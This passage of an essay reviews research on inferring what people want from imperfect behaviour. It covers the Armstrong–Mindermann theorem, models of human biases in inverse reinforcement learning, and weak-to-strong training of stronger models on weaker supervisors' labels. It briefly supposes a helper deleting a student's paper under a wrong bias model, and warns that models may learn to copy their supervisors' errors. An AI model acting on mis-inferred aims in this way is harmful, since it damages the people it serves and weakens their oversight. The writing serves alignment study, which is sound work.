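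It isn't clear why direct questions worked better for Li and colleagues than for Acquaye and colleagues. In Li's study, GPT-4o's ranking of SAT mathematics questions correlated at 0.55 with their real difficulty, but in Acquaye's, its estimates for the national test were nearly useless. Li and colleagues showed the models the right answers and asked about difficulty, while Acquaye and colleagues asked for percentages, which may be harder to judge.

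Some failures do seem to be failures of prediction. Borchers and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 estimate the chance that a chemistry student would get the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69%, and 83% with the additional information, but the students succeeded only about 36% of the time. When asked for a yes or no, it was right 54% of the time, while always predicting failure would have been right about 64% of the time. A smaller model, WizardLM-2, overestimated the students' chances even more, so being closer to a beginner's ability did not help here.

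Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classes were also poor at reproducing pupils' specific wrong answers. The most common simulated wrong answer matched the pupils' most common one on only 31% to 47% of questions, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. On questions with a popular wrong answer, Sadler and Sonnert's science teachers did about as well at naming it. Acquaye and colleagues didn't ask their models to name the most common wrong answer, so it is unclear whether the models couldn't identify it or could identify it but didn't give it when answering as pupils.

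## Telling an agent's mistakes apart from its aims

The researchers who compared language models with pupils knew which answers were wrong because they had an answer key, but nobody has one for what a person wants. Someone who buys the more expensive of two identical tins has made a mistake if he wants to save money, but not if he wants to support the shop. An observer who doesn't know the buyer's aim has to infer it from his actions, some of which may be mistakes.

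*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that knowing what a person would do in every possible situation doesn't, on its own, reveal what the person wants.

### One shopper, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split behaviour $\pi$ into two parts, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person wants to take that action. The planner is the procedure that turns those numbers into actions, so that $p(R) = \pi$, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows $\pi$ and has to find $p$ and $R$.

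Suppose a shopper chooses between two tins of beans and then between two tins of soup. The tins in each pair have the same contents but different prices. He takes the cheaper beans, but then he takes the more expensive soup, which has a "special offer" sticker. Several explanations fit these choices equally well, including the one most people would give, that he wants to save money and the sticker fooled him.

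| Explanation | How he chooses | Reward for cheap / expensive beans | Reward for cheap / expensive soup | What a helper should buy him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty, but fooled by stickers | Takes the tin with the higher reward, unless the other has a sticker | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Cheap beans, cheap soup |
| Perfectly rational | Always takes the higher reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Cheap beans, expensive soup |
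| Perfectly anti-rational | Always takes the lower reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Expensive beans, cheap soup |
| Indifferent | Takes these tins whatever the rewards are | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Anything |
| Wasteful, anti-rational and fooled by stickers | Takes the tin with the lower reward, unless the other has a sticker | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Expensive beans, expensive soup |

All five explanations predict the same purchases, but each implies something different about what a helper should buy for him. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which one is right. If he takes the cheap soup once the sticker is gone, the "perfectly rational" explanation still fits if we assume he likes expensive soup only when it has a sticker.

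The theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. A helper also has no safe strategy. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of tins limits its expected loss to half of the worst possible loss, and that is the best guarantee it can get.

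People do make the mistake of accepting the "perfectly rational" explanation, unlike the anti-rational and indifferent ones, which look silly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the sales that people like the products. A shopkeeper who reasoned this way would conclude that the shopper loves expensive soup and would put stickers on more of it.

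### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Solomonoff induction turns this preference into a method with a guaranteed limit on its prediction errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even this method can't identify the shopper's aims. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces it.

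1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by running one on the other. A program for any explanation is therefore almost a program for the behaviour, and can't be much shorter than the shortest such program.
2. Anyone who has a program for the behaviour can turn it into the indifferent explanation by adding "ignore the reward". To get the perfectly rational explanation, they add a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational explanation needs only a few minus signs more.
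3. So these three explanations are all nearly as short as any explanation can be.

In symbols, every explanation that fits satisfies

$$K(p,R) \ge K(\pi) - c,$$

and the three strange ones also satisfy $K(p,R) \le K(\pi) + c$, where $c$ is the length of a few fixed instructions. If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and $c$ is 100, the sensible explanation can be at most 200 bits shorter than the strange ones.

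Solomonoff's method halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so even 200 bits would matter. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, which they argue but do not prove. A sensible explanation has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour count as biases and how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Any particular explanation would therefore contain information about the person who drew it up, as well as the behaviour.

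This is plausible but not conclusive. If people's brains store aims and calculate actions from them, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same, and the sensible explanation could then be as short as any. But simplicity would still not distinguish the thrifty shopper from the wasteful one. A program that picks the lowest number is no longer than one that picks the highest, so reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. Preferring programs that run quickly doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as the behaviour it copies.

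The same kind of argument applies to physics, but the ambiguity matters more for a helper. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, and someone could propose "laws" that produce the same history whatever the starting conditions were. For many purposes, it makes no difference where physicists draw the line between the two, as long as their predictions are right. A helper has to draw the line between planner and reward somewhere, because it will try to satisfy the reward and correct for the planner.

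### More accurate models only imitate better

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar point in 2015, in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He considered it wide open.

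Christiano argues that a more accurate model of an expert is always better for a helper that only has to match the expert's performance. To do better than the expert, the helper needs to know which of the expert's actions to leave out, and a perfectly accurate model would include them all. He therefore called the model of human error "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model because it rewards accurate prediction, which doesn't separate the good parts of a decision from the bad.

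Christiano accepted that simple models of error work in narrow tasks, such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. It isn't even obvious that there is an answer to find. Christiano thought a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's aims.

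### Writing the mistakes into the model

Researchers call the task of working out a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. They usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. The probability of an action $a$ is proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is how much reward the action will eventually bring and $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. This works for slips but not for systematic errors. Suppose the noise makes the shopper take the wrong tin one time in ten. He would then take the wrong soup ten weeks in a row only once in ten billion times, so the model will conclude that he likes expensive soup.

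*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead added specific mistakes to the model, such as giving in to temptation. People often value a reward much more when it is close, and a common formula for this divides the reward's value by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience.

Suppose $k$ is 1, and a woman values lunch at a vegetarian café at 12 and doughnuts at 6. The nearest doughnut shop is 4 minutes away. The café is 7 minutes away, and the direct route passes another branch of the doughnut shop after 5 minutes. When she sets out, the café is worth 12/8 = 1.5 to her and the nearest doughnuts are worth 6/5 = 1.2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the other branch, the doughnuts there are worth 6 and the café, still 2 minutes away, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she goes in and eats doughnuts.

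An observer who knows about this bias can infer that she prefers the café, even though she ate doughnuts. If doughnuts had been her aim, she would have gone to the nearer shop. If she had foreseen the temptation, she might have taken a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and takes the longer route to the café on a third. Their model puts the probability that this person prefers the café at 59%, while a model without the bias points to a preference for doughnuts.

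Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. This supports the model only modestly, because people were almost evenly divided. The comparison also tests whether the model agrees with human observers, who could be wrong about what someone wants. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. They also give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

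People can also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, describes a model of an agent that plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added slips and temporary confusion about the goal to this model. They then showed people animations of a figure in a maze trying to reach one of three coloured gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once.

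In one animation, the figure uses its key on the first of two doors blocking the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys it will need, so it can no longer reach that gem. At that moment, people still inferred that it wanted the red gem, and so did the new model. The noisily rational model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach without a key. That model assumes that agents plan perfectly apart from slips, so it can't easily account for an agent locking itself out.

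Across 16 such animations, the new model's guesses correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. In another experiment, a figure stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people and the new model inferred that it meant "pear", while the noisily rational model favored words such as "reap" that took fewer moves to reach from there. In this experiment, the new model's guesses correlated at 0.86 with people's.

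People could infer the goal without diagnosing the mistake. Participants in the block experiment noticed mistakes 70% of the time when Alanqary and colleagues asked whether one had occurred, but they identified slips as slips only 20% of the time.

In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both what an agent wants and how much thinking it does. Their example is an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When finding the route takes a longer search, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the orange star is no further away. A noisily rational model can't explain the change because it depends only on how good each route is. A model with a limited search can explain it, and a helper who understood the limit could point the agent toward the orange star.

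Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that searched between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. It recovered the search limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for the noisily rational model. These were ideal conditions, because the agents made decisions exactly as the method assumed. In human chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an earlier method. The inferred amount of search rose with players' ratings and with the time they had. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that chess players want to win, so the method had to infer only how they planned.

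These models all get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming part of the answer. The observer starts with a short list of possible goals, which doesn't include getting stuck behind a door, and a short list of possible mistakes. Such lists are easy to write for doughnuts and gems. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe what can happen if the list is wrong. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A model that includes impatience but not the tendency to underestimate how long work takes might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. A helper using that model might delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

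### Learning the biases from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn an agent's planner from its behaviour, so that nobody would have to list the agent's biases. They simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. One agent planned perfectly. Two were impatient, like the woman on her way to lunch, but only one of them foresaw its own temptation. A short-sighted agent noticed only nearby rewards, an overconfident one took risky routes, and an underconfident one made long detours around penalties. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making 12 agents.

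Each method inferred the rewards from 8,000 examples of an agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues then planned the best possible route for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it earned. They also checked how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls had changed. Most methods used a neural network as the planner.

| Method | Perfect agent: moves predicted | Perfect agent: reward earned | All 12 agents: average reward earned |
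|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 61.3% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 59.8% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
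| Exact calculation, with no network | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |

The network that learned everything without a rational starting point predicted the perfect agent's moves best, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. This illustrates the theorem. When a planner and a reward are trained together, the reward can follow any convention that the planner also follows. For example, the reward could give the best square the lowest number, as long as the planner heads for low numbers. The pair would then predict the agent well, but anyone who tried to maximize the inferred reward would go to the wrong place.

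The exact calculation, by contrast, predicted only about a quarter of the perfect agent's moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but it found the rewards almost perfectly. Its average is lower because it did very badly on some of the noisy agents.

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones, but only when Shah and colleagues gave the program either some tasks with known rewards or a nearly rational initial planner. They also found that using a network reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. With the perfect agent, the exact calculation earned 98.1% and the learning methods earned at most 88.5%. Better networks could reduce that loss. The experiment also assumed that each agent plans the same way in every grid, and Shah and colleagues accept that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

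### Which assumptions are good enough

People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they define what counts as a reasonable aim or a reasonable way to pursue it, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer what people want.

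The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them. It contrasts this with Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict people's behavior by assuming they are rational. If the essay is right, we needn't reject an assumption just because it doesn't improve predictions. But the assumption can still be wrong, in the sense that the person concerned would reject it after thinking it over.

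Looking inside a mind may provide better evidence than watching its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than her opponent Bob's. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. The observer would still have to know what the program's variables stand for, and finding their equivalents in a human brain would be much harder.

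Mistakes can even make a person's aims easier to see, if the observer knows the bias behind them. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole, and the risk of falling in is so great that a rational agent walks away whichever reward is larger. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it prefers.

Difficult decisions can help too. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If she is weighing the risks correctly, she must think missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. Her decisions about patients who are obviously ill or obviously healthy wouldn't show this, because almost any doctor would make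 the same ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, observers can work out someone's exact preferences from uncertain decisions even if the decisions aren't the best possible.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if an agent has some chance of taking every action, its behaviour can pass as noisily rational for some reward, which need not be the agent's own. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent is noisily rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if the agent is noisily rational, its behaviour can't fully determine its reward, because some changes to the reward never affect behaviour, such as adding a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it.

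*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a detailed model of mistakes with an assumed limit on how much reward each observed person loses through them. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

Suppose three thrifty shoppers each choose from ten pairs of tins, one cheap and one expensive in each pair. Stickers mislead the first into buying expensive soup, the second expensive peas and the third expensive tomatoes, but they otherwise buy the cheap tins. The observer assumes that all three have the same aims, that one tin in each pair is worth 1 point and the other 0, and that no shopper loses more than one point. A reward that favours expensive soup and otherwise cheap tins fits the first shopper perfectly. But the other two would each lose two points, one for buying cheap soup and one for buying expensive peas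 or tomatoes, so the observer can reject it. Only the reward that favours the cheap tin in every pair meets the assumptions, so the observer can identify the shoppers' aim even though each made a mistake.

This wouldn't work if the same sticker had fooled all three, because a taste for expensive soup would then explain everyone's choices. Many human biases are widely shared, so observing more people may not expose them. A reward of zero for everything also passes every test, because no choice scores worse than any other. Someone also has to state how badly people can err, and if they underestimate this, the method may discard the true reward.

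### Copying a supervisor's mistakes

Developers face a similar problem when they train a strong AI model on the judgments of weaker supervisors. Some of the supervisors' labels are wrong, and the model has to learn the truth from them. Suppose the girl who always takes the smaller digit from the larger marks a model's sums. "Give the correct answer" and "give the answer she would give" agree on 58 − 32 but not on 52 − 38. Her marks fit the second instruction perfectly, so a model that learns only to match them should end up answering 52 − 38 with 26 instead of 14.

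*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) measured how far this happens, using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took millions of times more computing power to train than the smallest.

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

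They then calculated what fraction of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large model the student had closed. If the small model scores 60%, the well-taught large model 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On chess puzzles, larger students closed less of the gap than smaller ones with the same supervisor.

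The students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they copied some of its errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share wrong answers on at least 10% of the questions. But larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors are hard to fit with little data. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned more of the supervisor's errors.

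Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this closed nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks, up from about 25%, and the student copied fewer errors. The method relies on a confident student being more likely to be right than its supervisor. That was usually true on these tasks, but no one could have learned it from the labels alone. When the two models were closer in ability, the method helped less or made things worse.

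Later work found that the students' resistance to errors doesn't last. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) trained students on between 8 and 512 billion tokens, or pieces of text, with a weaker model as the teacher. The students beat the teacher only when data was limited. With enough data, their errors increased again until they performed no better than the teacher. A larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes, so with enough examples it matches the teacher everywhere. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly recommends against training the strong model too long on the weak model's labels, and finds that the weak model's quality limits the result.

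Researchers have proposed several reasons why students surpass their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, training that discourages complicated solutions, and stopping training before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in simple mathematical models that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and use its own earlier training for parts that the teacher can't represent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the student and teacher as having complementary knowledge, which could explain how a student that starts at 60% can reach 75% after learning from a teacher that scores 70%.

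*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proved that, for a simple kind of model, the student's errors can't shrink at a faster rate than the teacher's as the data increase if the teacher is already tuned as well as possible. They sometimes can if the teacher isn't well tuned, even where the teacher's errors never shrink to zero.

None of these explanations requires the student to recognise the teacher's errors as errors. A student may avoid them simply because it already knows better answers and has seen too few examples to learn the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may copy human errors more easily than the students in their experiments copied the errors of small models, because future models will probably already know in detail how people behave. A model that can predict which mistakes its supervisor will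 make needs far fewer labels to learn to reproduce them.
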